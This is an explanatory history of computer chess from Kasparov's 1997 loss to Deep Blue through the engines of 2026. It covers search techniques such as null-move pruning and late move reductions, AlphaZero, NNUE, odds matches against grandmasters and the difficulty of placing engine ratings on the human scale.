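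Kasparov asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations. Later in May he complained in *Time* that he had still not received all of them. IBM eventually published the logs on its website. In 2015, a commenter signing as Joel Benjamin wrote under Silver's article that Kasparov had seen the logs immediately after the match, and that they showed every move as the program's first choice just before it was played. Another reader objected that IBM could have edited the logs before releasing them.

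Later engines provide evidence that IBM had no way to alter. Silver found that three leading engines of 2015 all chose Deep Blue's 36th move, the pawn exchange. One of them also showed that Deep Blue could have made the queen move first and still kept a strong advantage by putting its bishop on e4 next. These results undermine the reason for the accusation, because a program can prefer these moves without human help. One of Silver's readers pointed out that they do not prove Deep Blue found the moves itself in 1997.

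Kasparov eventually withdrew the charge. In *Deep Thinking*, his 2017 book about the matches, he wrote, "I was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology." He said that within five years commercial programs on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, and that his laptop now chose the bishop move in under ten seconds. While writing the book, he gained respect for the IBM team but came to think less of both his own play and the machine's.

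### How much the score proved

Hsu calculated Deep Blue's performance rating in the match as about 2875, against Kasparov's rating of about 2815, but did not take the figure too seriously because it was based on only six games. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each will win a six-game match about 39 per cent of the time, and the other 22 per cent of matches will be tied. A machine 100 points weaker than Kasparov would still win about one such match in ten. The result therefore proved that a computer could beat the world champion in a match at normal tournament speed, but not that Deep Blue was the stronger player. The victory won the team the final Fredkin prize of $100,000.

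Schaeffer and Plaat doubted that it was. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. They also noted that Deep Blue had not shown it could beat other leading grandmasters, such as Anatoly Karpov, whose positional style might have given it more trouble. IBM had paid for the match, so the machine never had to qualify by beating other challengers.

Kasparov also had less information than his opponent. Deep Blue's team could study all his published games, but IBM refused to show him games by the new machine. He prepared against commercial programs instead and, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than those. The full 1997 machine had played no tournament games, but Deep Blue Jr. had played two matches against grandmasters that year, winning both 1½–½. Those games could have helped Kasparov, who had learned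 to exploit the earlier machine's weaknesses within four games in 1996. The team's advantage in preparation was smaller than this suggests, because none of the openings it had prepared especially for Kasparov came up.

Between games the team changed some of the evaluation weights, as the rules allowed. Hsu had made the weights adjustable for this purpose. Benjamin said the claim that anyone had changed the program during a game was nonsense, and compared the changes between games to what human players do. That is a reasonable defence of the match as a contest, but the changes make the score harder to interpret as a measure of the machine, because Kasparov played slightly different versions of the program and it relied on people to learn from earlier games.

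Kasparov demanded a rematch of ten games over 20 days, with an independent organiser, and asked to receive the logs of ten earlier games in advance. IBM refused. Benjamin said the company had nothing to gain and wanted to use the expensive machine for something else. IBM had estimated the free publicity from the 1997 match at $500 million, and a loss could have spoiled some of it.

Ten more games would have shown whether Kasparov could adapt to the new machine as he had to the old one, but they would not have settled who was stronger. The standard error of a rating difference estimated from six games between such players is about 100 points, and from ten games it is still nearly 80. Deep Blue never competed again, so later tests against the best players used programs running on ordinary computers.

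## Microcomputer programs and the last champion matches, 1977 to 2006

Most of those programs grew out of the chess computers that companies began selling for the home in 1977. In Hamburg on 6 June 1985, Kasparov, who was 22 and about to challenge for the world title, played 32 of these computers at once, all top models from four leading manufacturers. He won every game in a session that lasted more than five hours. In the account reproduced in History of Information's *Kasparov Defeats 32 Different Chess Computers*, he said the perfect score had not come as much of a surprise.

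Kasparov had trouble in only one game, against a machine sold under his name. *Kasparov and thirty years of computer chess* (Friedel, 2015) includes his notes on it. He had drifted into a worse position, so he gave up a rook for a knight, a sacrifice he called "objectively terrible", gambling that the machine would go after more material. It did, attacking one of his rooks when it needed to defend one of its own, and he won with a mating attack. He wrote that strong players of the time considered tactics the main weakness of home computers, especially combinations more than a few moves deep.

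If the machines played at about 1850, the Elo formula gives Kasparov, rated 2715, an expected score of 31.8 out of 32. The 1850 figure is a guess based on later ratings of similar machines, and the calculation ignores the handicap of playing 32 games at once.

The best microcomputer programs were already stronger than this suggests. In 1986 one of them, Rebel, had the advantage in its last-round game at the world computer championship in Cologne. Marsland notes that a win would have made it the first microcomputer to take the open title, ahead of Cray Blitz and Hitech.

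### The Aegon tournaments and the Harvard Cup

From 1986 to 1997 the Dutch computer chess federation ran a yearly tournament in The Hague, hosted by the insurance company Aegon. Equal numbers of people and computers took part, and every game was between a person and a computer.

| Year | Players per side | Human points | Computer points | Computers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 11 | 41½ | 35½ | 46% |
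| 1987 | 13 | 39½ | 38½ | 49% |
| 1988 | 16 | 53 | 43 | 45% |
| 1989 | 16 | 57½ | 23 | 29% |
| 1990 | 14 | 47 | 37 | 44% |
| 1991 | 20 | 74 | 46 | 38% |
| 1992 | 24 | 84 | 60 | 42% |
| 1993 | 32 | 93½ | 98½ | 51% |
| 1994 | 38 | 114 | 114 | 50% |
| 1995 | 48 | 132 | 155 | 54% |
| 1996 | 50 | 137½ | 162½ | 54% |
| 1997 | 50 | 148½ | 151½ | 51% |

(The recorded points for 1989 and 1995 differ slightly from the number of games played.)

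The computers first finished ahead in 1993 and never lost again. Müller and Schaeffer (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, warn against treating the series as an experiment, because both line-ups changed too much from year to year. The human team at first consisted of local players, and the first grandmaster joined in 1989. As stronger grandmasters followed, the computers had to improve just to keep the same share of the points. A person still had the best individual score every year except 1990, when Hitech won.

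The Harvard Cup, which ran in 1989 and from 1991 to 1995, is easier to interpret because the human players were all grandmasters. Each side had 25 minutes per game. In the first event Deep Thought, Hitech, ChipTest and a Mephisto home computer scored only 2½ points out of 16, less than a year after Deep Thought had shared first place at Long Beach. The later computer teams consisted mostly of microcomputer programs:

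| Year | Grandmasters | Computers | Computers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| 1992 | 18 | 7 | 28% |
| 1993 | 27 | 9 | 25% |
| 1994 | 29½ | 18½ | 39% |
| 1995 | 23½ | 12½ | 35% |

By the Elo formula, the microcomputers went from about 190 points below the grandmasters in 1991 to about 110 below in 1995. They would probably have been further behind at the slower speed of tournament chess.

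### Fast games and a world title

Microcomputers first beat the best players in fast games. In May 1994 Fritz 3, a program for personal computers, played 17 grandmasters in a tournament of five-minute games in Munich. It ran on a 90 MHz Pentium, then Intel's latest processor. According to ChessBase (2021), the company that publishes Fritz, the program beat players including Kasparov, Anand and Kramnik, and tied with Kasparov for first place. Its performance rating was above 2800. Kasparov then won a playoff without losing a game.

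Later that year Richard Lang's program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a tournament of 25-minute games in London. It was the first time a computer had beaten the world champion in an official game. Anand eliminated the program in the next round. Neither event shows how strong the programs were in slower games. Fritz had a performance rating of 2554 in a grandmaster tournament in Katowice in May 1995.

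In the same month, 24 programs met in Hong Kong for the world computer championship, which was open to hardware of any size. The favourite, IBM's Deep Thought 2, played under the name Deep Blue Prototype. It led after four of the five rounds but lost to Fritz in the last. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists Fritz and another program, Star Socrates, finishing on 4 points, with IBM's machine third on 3½. Fritz won the playoff for the title, again running on a 90 MHz Pentium.

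Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, explained a few days later why the IBM machine had lost to Fritz. Fritz reached a known opening through an unusual move order, and the IBM machine's automatically generated opening book ended there. The machine later found a move that might have held the position, but the telephone link failed before it could play the move. After a restart it did not have enough time to find the move again. Hsu added that his machine had beaten Fritz easily in test games and had begun the last round with about a 90 per cent chance of winning the title.

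Fritz's win shows that the gap had become small enough for a personal computer to win with some luck, though a single game with a broken connection is poor evidence that Fritz was the stronger player. Hsu made a similar point about a fault in his hardware, which could not recognise repeated positions. The fault had never hurt the team before Hong Kong, and he took its sudden importance as a sign of how much the other programs had improved.

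### Null-move pruning

Part of that improvement came from null-move pruning, a new kind of selective search. It is based on the assumption that in almost any chess position, making the best move is better than making no move. A program can therefore test a position with little computation by letting the side to move pass.

Suppose Black already has a line that holds White to +0.3. The search reaches a different position in which Black has lost a knight for nothing, and it is White's turn. An ordinary alpha-beta search would try White's moves until one of them scored at least +0.3. With null-move pruning, the program works as follows:

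1. White passes, and Black moves next.
2. The program searches Black's moves, but less deeply than it would after a real White move. In *Micro-Max 4*, a description of one small chess program, the reduction is two ply.
3. If White's score is still at least +0.3, the program abandons the position. White was doing well enough without moving, so a real move should do at least as well, and Black would never enter this line.
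4. If the score falls below +0.3, Black has a threat. The program then searches White's real moves in the normal way.

If each ply multiplies the work by six, searching two ply less means the test takes about 1/36 as much work as searching one real move to full depth, so a failed test wastes little time. Donninger, whose 1993 article helped to popularise the method, applied it recursively, allowing further passes inside the shortened search.

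Frans Morsch, who wrote Fritz, told ChessBase that the program was built around this idea and that the idea made its search ten times faster. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months to two years, faster hardware would have taken five to seven years to provide the same gain. Ernst Heinz later made the reduction vary with the situation, which saved his program DarkThought another 10 to 30 per cent of its work.

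The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. Passing would then be better than any legal move, so the test gives too high a score and the program may discard a line it should have searched. Regan notes that zugzwang occurs mostly in endgames, where a program can detect the danger in advance and switch the test off. The shortened search can also miss a threat that takes too many moves to carry out. Morsch accepted that this made his program overlook things, but said it happened rarely.

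Null-move pruning uses a search to decide what to discard, so it is less likely than the filters of the old type B programs to throw out a winning sacrifice. If White gives up a queen to threaten mate, the program tests the position by having Black pass, finds that White can mate, and so searches the position normally instead of pruning it. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) credits the method with ending the dominance of brute-force programs in the early 1990s, because it allowed much deeper searches with little tactical risk.

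Some leading programs did not use null moves. In a message quoted by Theron (1998), Robert Hyatt wrote that the programmers of Rebel and MChess had said they did without them. Lang and Rebel's programmer, Ed Schröder, instead used chess knowledge to decide which moves to skip.

### Why software improved faster than chips

A programmer writing for personal computers could change a rule, start a test match the same day and try something else the next week. Müller and Schaeffer describe how these programmers used that freedom to refine the rules for searching some lines more deeply than others. The programmers also worked through the endgames one type at a time, because a bishop endgame and a rook endgame need different knowledge, and chose openings that suited each program's style.

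A chip designer had to wait much longer to correct a mistake. Hsu knew in 1995 that his chips could not detect repeated positions, but fixing this required a new chip, which took three years to design. In the months before Hong Kong, the new chip existed only as a simulation that searched about one position a second. The simulation needed the team's only computer with enough memory, so Deep Thought 2 stayed switched off for most of that time.

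Microcomputer programmers also got faster hardware without having to design it. The *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ* (Pribut, 1995) lists ratings for Chess Genius, taken from a Swedish list of games between computers, that show the gains from programming and hardware separately. On a 486 processor, version 1.0 was rated 2285, version 2.0 was rated 2342 and version 3.0 was rated 2368. Moving version 3.0 to a 90 MHz Pentium raised its rating to 2439. Two rounds of programming gained 83 points, and a new processor gained 71. The margins of error were 30 to 50 points, so the two gains were about equal.

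### Anti-computer play

As programs improved, people began to adapt their moves to computer opponents. They usually still followed Levy's method of keeping the position closed and waiting, because programs of the early 1990s manoeuvred poorly behind a wall of pawns. In a book that Pribut summarises, Levy and Raymond Keene suggested letting the computer castle first, castling on the other side and then advancing pawns against its king.

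Some players tried an odd early move to get the computer out of its opening book. Others exploited its tendency to overvalue material. David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, would give up a pawn and attack the king. He scored 11½ out of 12 at the Aegon tournaments of 1992 and 1993. In one of those games, Hitech let a rook get trapped in the middle of the board. Its evaluation function still counted the rook at full value, so material looked level when Bronstein was in effect well ahead.

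By the middle of the decade these methods often failed. In 1994 Alexander Shabalov left the opening book on his second move against the program WChess and lost. In 1995 Susan Polgar aimed for an endgame against MChess Pro because she believed computers played endgames badly, but she also lost.

Anti-computer play became less effective for two main reasons. Programmers worked to fix each known weakness, mostly by adding terms to the evaluation function that took little time to compute. Deeper search also turned long-term problems into short-term ones. A program that searches six ply cannot see a pawn break that takes eight moves to prepare, but one that searches 16 ply may see it and stop it. Anti-computer play gave people fewer chances to make a tactical mistake, but it could not remove them all.

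### The matches after Deep Blue

The table gives the computer's score first. All games used tournament time controls except six of Rebel's eight.

| Year | Match | Hardware | Special conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Rebel 10 v Anand | Personal computer | Four blitz games, two of 15 minutes a side, two at tournament speed | 5–3 |
| 2000 | Deep Junior at Dortmund | Standard processors | One game against each of nine grandmasters | 4½–4½ |
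| 2002 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | Commercially available computer | Practice copy and adjournments for Kramnik | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior v Kasparov | Commercially available computer, 3 million positions a second | None | 3–3 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz v Kasparov | Commercially available computer | Virtual board seen through 3D glasses, spoken moves | 2–2 |
| 2004 | Three programs v three grandmasters, Bilbao | 16-processor special machine, four-processor server, notebook | None | 8½–3½ |
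| 2005 | Hydra v Adams | 64 processors with custom hardware | None | 5½–½ |
| 2005 | Three programs v three former FIDE champions, Bilbao | Hydra and two commercial programs | None | 8–4 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | Two Intel Xeon processors, 8 million positions a second | Practice copy, view of the program's opening book, smaller endgame tables | 4–2 |

Rebel's win over Anand, then ranked second in the world, came entirely from the fast games. Rebel won the blitz 3–1 and the 15-minute games 1½–½, but Anand won the two tournament games 1½–½. Two years later Deep Junior scored 50 per cent at tournament speed in one of the strongest events of the year. Its nine opponents had an average rating of about 2700, so its even score gave it a performance rating of about 2700. It beat Peter Leko and Robert Hübner and lost to Kramnik and Jeroen Piket.

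Kramnik took the world title from Kasparov later in 2000. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he describes preparing for Deep Fritz by checking the 1997 Deep Blue games with Fritz on a laptop. He was surprised that Fritz chose the same moves as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when deep calculation mattered, and usually slightly better ones in positional decisions.

The conditions of the 2002 match in Bahrain favoured Kramnik. The programmers had to stop changing Deep Fritz well before the match, and Kramnik practised against a copy for months. If a game went past move 56, he could adjourn overnight and analyse the position with his copy. He won the second and third games with patient anti-computer play. In the fifth he blundered a piece. In the sixth he abandoned his patient style and sacrificed a piece for an attack. Fritz defended accurately and Kramnik resigned, although later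 analysis suggested that he could still have drawn. Without those two losses he would have won the match comfortably, so the 4–4 score is evidence of human unreliability as much as of the program's strength.

Kasparov drew two matches against programs in 2003. In the last game against Deep Junior he offered a draw from a decent position, and said afterwards that he had been afraid of blundering. Against X3D Fritz he thought he had played better overall and lost only one game, through a single mistake.

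Regan used Rybka 3, a strong later engine, to compare the quality of the two sides' moves in these matches. In the six one-on-one matches from Rebel to the second Deep Fritz match, the computer's rating was always higher, even when the match score was level. In 2002, for example, he rated Deep Fritz's play at 3055 and Kramnik's at 2885. However, the margins of error were about 150 points each, and the gap exceeded the combined uncertainty only in the matches with X3D Fritz and Hydra. Regan also warns that his method partly measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's, which probably helps other engines.

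The drawn matches ended in 2004. In Bilbao that October, three grandmasters won only one of their twelve games against computers. Sergey Karjakin, the youngest and lowest-rated of the three, won it against Deep Junior. Hydra and Fritz each scored 3½ out of 4, although Hydra ran on a special 16-processor machine in Abu Dhabi and Fritz on a notebook computer.

Hydra was the last important special-purpose chess machine. Its custom boards used field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so the team could correct a fault without waiting years for a new chip. In June 2005 a 64-processor version played six games against Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, winning five and drawing one. That score corresponds to a lead of about 420 Elo points. Hydra remains well ahead even after a generous allowance for the short match and for Adams's preparation,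 which critics said was less thorough than Kasparov's and Kramnik's.

At the second Bilbao event, on 21 November 2005, Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. This is the last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.

### Kramnik's second match and the end of the contests

Kramnik was still world champion when he played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in November and December 2006. The program examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Kramnik had received a copy in October, and during the opening he could see the program's display, including its book moves and their past results. The organisers limited its endgame tables to five pieces, although six-piece tables existed.

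He played quietly for five games, as he had at the start of the first match. This time he drew four of them and won none, though some commentators thought he had missed a win in the first. He lost the second by overlooking a mate in one in a level position. Needing a win in the last game to tie the match, he chose the sharp Sicilian Defence and lost. Anti-computer play could still draw against the best program of 2006, but it no longer won games that could offset a blunder.

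Three years later a mobile phone played at a similar level. Pocket Fritz 4, running the Hiarcs 13 engine on a 528 MHz HTC phone, won nine games and drew one at the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires in August 2009, for a performance rating of 2898. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered that rating by about 130 points. Regan estimated 2905 from the moves themselves, close to his estimate of 2850 for Deep Blue in 1997. The phone searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue.

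Matches on equal terms stopped because nobody doubted the result anymore. After Bonn, the computer scientist Monroe Newborn said he did not know what anyone could gain from another match. "The science is done," he said. Kramnik thought that beating a top program was still just possible in 2006, but that people had no chance by around 2010. Grandmasters kept playing engines, but mostly with a head start. In September 2008 Vadim Milov, rated 2705, beat the engine Rybka 1½–½ when it played Black and started a pawn down, and 2½–1½ when Rybka started without a rook and Milov without a minor piece. Rybka won 1½–½ in two games without a handicap.

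## Chess engines from 2006 to 2026

Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 with alpha-beta search, null-move pruning and an evaluation function written by hand. Over the next twenty years, programmers made the search much narrower, automated the testing of changes and replaced the evaluation function with a neural network.

### Late move reductions

When a program starts a new round of iterative deepening, it has already ranked the moves. If the ranking is good, the twentieth move on the list is rarely the best. With late move reductions, the program searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest several ply less deeply. If a later move scores better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth. The method spread in the mid-2000s, partly through Fruit and Glaurung, two engines whose code anyone could read.

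Alpha-beta alone leaves an effective branching factor of about 6, roughly the square root of the number of legal moves. Regan explains that searching the later moves three or four ply less deeply takes so little computation that the program does about as much work as if each position had fewer than four moves. This brings the effective branching factor below 2, the square root of four.

A search of a billion positions reaches between 11 and 12 ply with an effective branching factor of 6, and about 30 ply with a factor of 2. In an example from Regan, Stockfish 8, running on one core of an eight-year-old PC, reached 26 ply in a difficult test position within 20 seconds. If it examined about a million positions a second, its factor was 1.9. At the same speed with a factor of 6, reaching 26 ply would have taken more than five million years.

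The reductions can delay the discovery of tactics. If they halve the depth to which a line is searched, the engine may not find a mate along it until the nominal search depth is twice the depth of the mate.

### Stockfish's public testing

Marco Costalba developed the Stockfish engine from Tord Romstad's Glaurung in 2008. It is free, and anyone can propose a change to it. Since 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to Fishtest, a system started by Gary Linscott that plays each changed version against the current one.

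Most useful changes gain only a point or two, which a short match cannot detect. If 60 per cent of games are draws, a match needs about 48,000 games to bring the standard error of the rating difference down to one point. Fishtest saves time with a sequential test. After each batch of games, it calculates how much more likely the results would be if the change gained, say, two points than if it gained nothing. The change passes when the logarithm of that ratio reaches 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94, which keeps the chance of either kind of error to about 5 per cent. Bad changes often fail within a few thousand games. Changes that pass in fast games usually have to pass again in slower ones.

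The project's release notes give the combined effect of many such changes:

| Version | Compared with | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 6 | 5 | 50 |
| Stockfish 7 | 6 | about 60 |
| Stockfish 11 | 10 | 50 |
| Stockfish 16 | 15 | up to 50 |
| Stockfish 17 | 16 | up to 46 |
| Stockfish 18 | 17 | up to 46 |
| Stockfish 19 | 18 | up to 44 |

The last three gains add up to at most 136 points in a little over three years, based on self-play.

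### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the game's result.

AlphaZero does not use alpha-beta. It builds a search tree one position at a time, starting from the current position and choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

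Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value the search has found for the move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

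After each game, training moves v towards the actual result and moves the probabilities towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so training on its choices improves the network, which in turn strengthens the next search. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of training and passed Stockfish 8 after about four hours. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, so those four hours used about 20,000 chip-hours.

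In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of 100 rating points. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Romstad objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. Stockfish was also a year-old version, running on 64 processor threads with only one gigabyte for its transposition table. Others pointed out that it had no opening book.

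DeepMind answered most of these objections in a December 2018 article in *Science*. The new match had 1,000 games, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes for its hash table. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which reduced its lead to 52 Elo points. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. The two programs still ran on different kinds of hardware, so the result does not show which used its computing power better.

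DeepMind never released AlphaZero. In January 2020 the developers of Stockfish 11 estimated that it was 150 Elo points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten in 2017. Stockfish 11 may therefore have been stronger than the AlphaZero of that match, but the two never played each other.

Volunteers rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that began playing in 2018. Early that year, running on one consumer graphics card, it played very fast games against grandmaster Andrew Tang. Tang scored 4 points out of 44, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. By 2019 Leela was winning major engine events, and in 2020 it beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of Chess.com's computer championship.

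### A neural network fast enough for alpha-beta

Leela's network was too slow for an engine that examined tens of millions of positions a second on ordinary processors. Yu Nasu, a programmer of shogi (Japanese chess), had published a faster kind of network, NNUE, in 2018. It saves work by updating its calculation after each move instead of starting again.

In the first version for Stockfish, the network had about 41,000 inputs for each player's view of the board. Each input represented the player's king on one square and another piece on another. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so no more than 30 inputs could be active at once. Each active input added 256 numbers to a running total, so calculating the total from scratch took up to 7,680 additions. An ordinary quiet move turned one input off and another on, so updating the total took 256 subtractions and 256 additions.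 The program had to rebuild a player's total only when that player's king moved. The later layers were small enough to recalculate every time.

Stockfish adopted the network in August 2020 and gained between 80 and 100 rating points in the project's own tests, more than most full releases had. The network made each evaluation slower, so the gain came from judging positions better. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* calls the change successful in the championship that followed. The results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* show a smaller effect against Leela. Stockfish won the 100-game final before the change by seven points and the one after it by nine, though Leela was also improving and the openings differed.

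Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation altogether in 2024. Its networks now learn largely from Leela's evaluations. For version 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. The leading alpha-beta engine therefore depends on knowledge that Leela acquired through self-play.

### Chess without search, and language models

In February 2024 DeepMind tested how well a network could play without looking ahead. Its researchers took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 score the legal moves in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict those scores. The largest version had 270 million parameters and played the move with the best predicted score.

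DeepMind's network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE's. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman equates a Lichess blitz rating of 2860 with a FIDE blitz rating of 2582 in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). By that conversion, the network played blitz at about grandmaster level against people, though it had learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported that a transformer with a better way of representing the board matched DeepMind's network with a thirtieth of the computation.

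General language models had covered only part of the human range by 2025. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, played at about 1750, but many later chat models were much weaker. In August 2025, eight leading models played a knockout tournament on Google's Kaggle platform. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final, and Magnus Carlsen, commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1200. The models of late 2026 are far more capable in general, so these results probably understate how well they can play.

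### The leading engines in 2026

Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). Earlier that year, Stockfish won its twelfth consecutive season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), beating Reckless 59–41 in a final that ran from January to April. Reckless, a newcomer, ended a long run of finals between Stockfish and Leela.

Several other engines are close behind Stockfish. According to *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* (2026), Stockfish had 30 points after 52 games in the semifinals of Chess.com's championship in January, while Torch and Reckless each had 26½ and Leela was sixth with 23, also after 52 games. In a list from CCRL (2025) for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces at the start, Torch, Stockfish and Reckless were rated within 13 points of one another, at about 4080. These ratings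 come from games between engines and are not on FIDE's scale.

Draws make the best engines hard to separate. An engine that wins one game in ten and draws the rest scores 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 points. Organisers therefore start games from openings that favour one side, and the engines take turns playing that side. Stockfish's record in TCEC finals shows the effect:

| Final | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
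|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Houdini | 17 | 75 | 8 |
| 2018–19 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| August–October 2020 | Leela | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| August–October 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws have become less common since 2019 because the engines play from heavily biased openings, not because they play worse. According to the African Chess Confederation, the engines had become so strong that only such openings could separate them. Some openings are so one-sided that each engine wins with the better side, which adds a win and a loss to each engine's record without changing the margin.

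Less biased games better show the natural draw rate. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports that only 26 of 200 games were decisive, so 87 per cent were draws. Today's engines make fewer mistakes, so they probably draw well over nine in ten games when they start from level openings and play at a slow speed.

### Odds matches against grandmasters

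Engines now play grandmasters mainly in odds games, in which the engine starts without one or more of its pieces. Most of the recent matches have used special versions of Leela. Kaufman, who compiled Mac Hack's opening book as a student in 1967, helps develop these versions and runs them on his home computers.

An ordinary engine plays badly when giving odds because it assumes its opponent will play as well as it does. In a lost position it rates losing moves about equally and may exchange pieces, which makes the opponent's extra material count for more. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how the developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker, and later trained networks for particular handicaps. The resulting versions keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes.

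| Year | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 15–3 |
| 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 3½–4½ |
| 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8½–½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
| 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
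| 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen (Xiong without a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

The Lenderman result comes from an unofficial match reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Kaufman reported the Benjamin and Caruana scores in the forum thread that Blass (2025) quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, and the Nakamura scores in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Caruana was ranked second in the world at the time.

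Thinking time greatly affects an engine's strength. Leela began its eight-game match against Benjamin, who had worked on Deep Blue, taking about a second per move. Benjamin won the first two games and lost only one of the eight. After the third game, Leela's operators let it search 50% more positions, and it narrowly won the rest of the match, though Kaufman said this could be a coincidence.

At the Jerusalem event in November 2025, Leela gave rook odds at classical speed. It scored 71 per cent against a field with an average FIDE rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. In blitz at the same odds, it had scored 75 per cent against grandmasters in the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), all five human wins had a Stockfish accuracy score of at least 97 per cent.

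From these results, Kaufman estimates that a classical match would be fair for a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The knight-odds estimate rests on little classical evidence, mainly the Benjamin match and one win against an international master. If it is right, the handicap that gives a strong grandmaster an even game has grown from roughly a pawn, as in Vadim Milov's 2008 games with Rybka, to a knight. Part of that change comes from training Leela specifically for odds play.

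## Placing engine ratings on the human scale and dating the crossing

CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines, gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of nearly 3800 on its list for fast games, about 900 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026) reports a rating of about 3600 for the same engine on CCRL's list for slower games. Neither number predicts how Stockfish would score against Carlsen, because engines and people now play in separate pools.

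Few games have connected human and engine ratings. Regan estimated that notable games between people and computers under standard tournament conditions numbered in the low hundreds over 40 years. No version of any machine had played more than about a dozen of them, and the United States federation labels a person's rating provisional if it rests on 25 games or fewer. Robert Hyatt gave an extreme example in an argument with Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, writing that if monkeys played chess only against other monkeys, some of them could easily have ratings above 2800.

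### The Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) tried for many years to keep the human and engine rating pools connected. Its members started a rating list in 1984 and played the games at home on their own computers. They played at 40 moves in two hours, usually in matches of 20 games. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games.

Those games could only rank the computers against one another. To set the overall level, SSDF used several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments, and found the resulting ratings fairly consistent with the yearly Aegon results. The ratings were on the Swedish national scale. In about 1995 SSDF thought American ratings ran some 150 points higher than Swedish ones, but the version of its explanation that Laight quoted in 1999 put the gap at 50, which would make a computer's converted American rating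 100 points lower.

SSDF also had to correct the overall level of its ratings repeatedly, always downwards. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totalling 180 to 185 points, with the largest, about 70 points, in 1989. In 2000 SSDF subtracted another 100 points because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's.

Tomic (2000) offered an explanation in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a few months before the last cut. Programs had similar strengths and weaknesses, so a program slightly better at short-range tactics beat the others by more than it would have beaten people of the same standard. The list therefore exaggerated the differences between programs, with ratings too high at the top and too low at the bottom. Subtracting the same number of points from every program could not correct this. Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in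 the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 for games between computers. With 300, a score of 76 per cent would imply a gap of 150 points instead of 200.

If Tomic was right, the corrections all went in the same direction because the programs kept improving. Each new generation extended the top of the list, where ratings were most inflated, so a level that suited one year's best programs was too high for the best programs a few years later.

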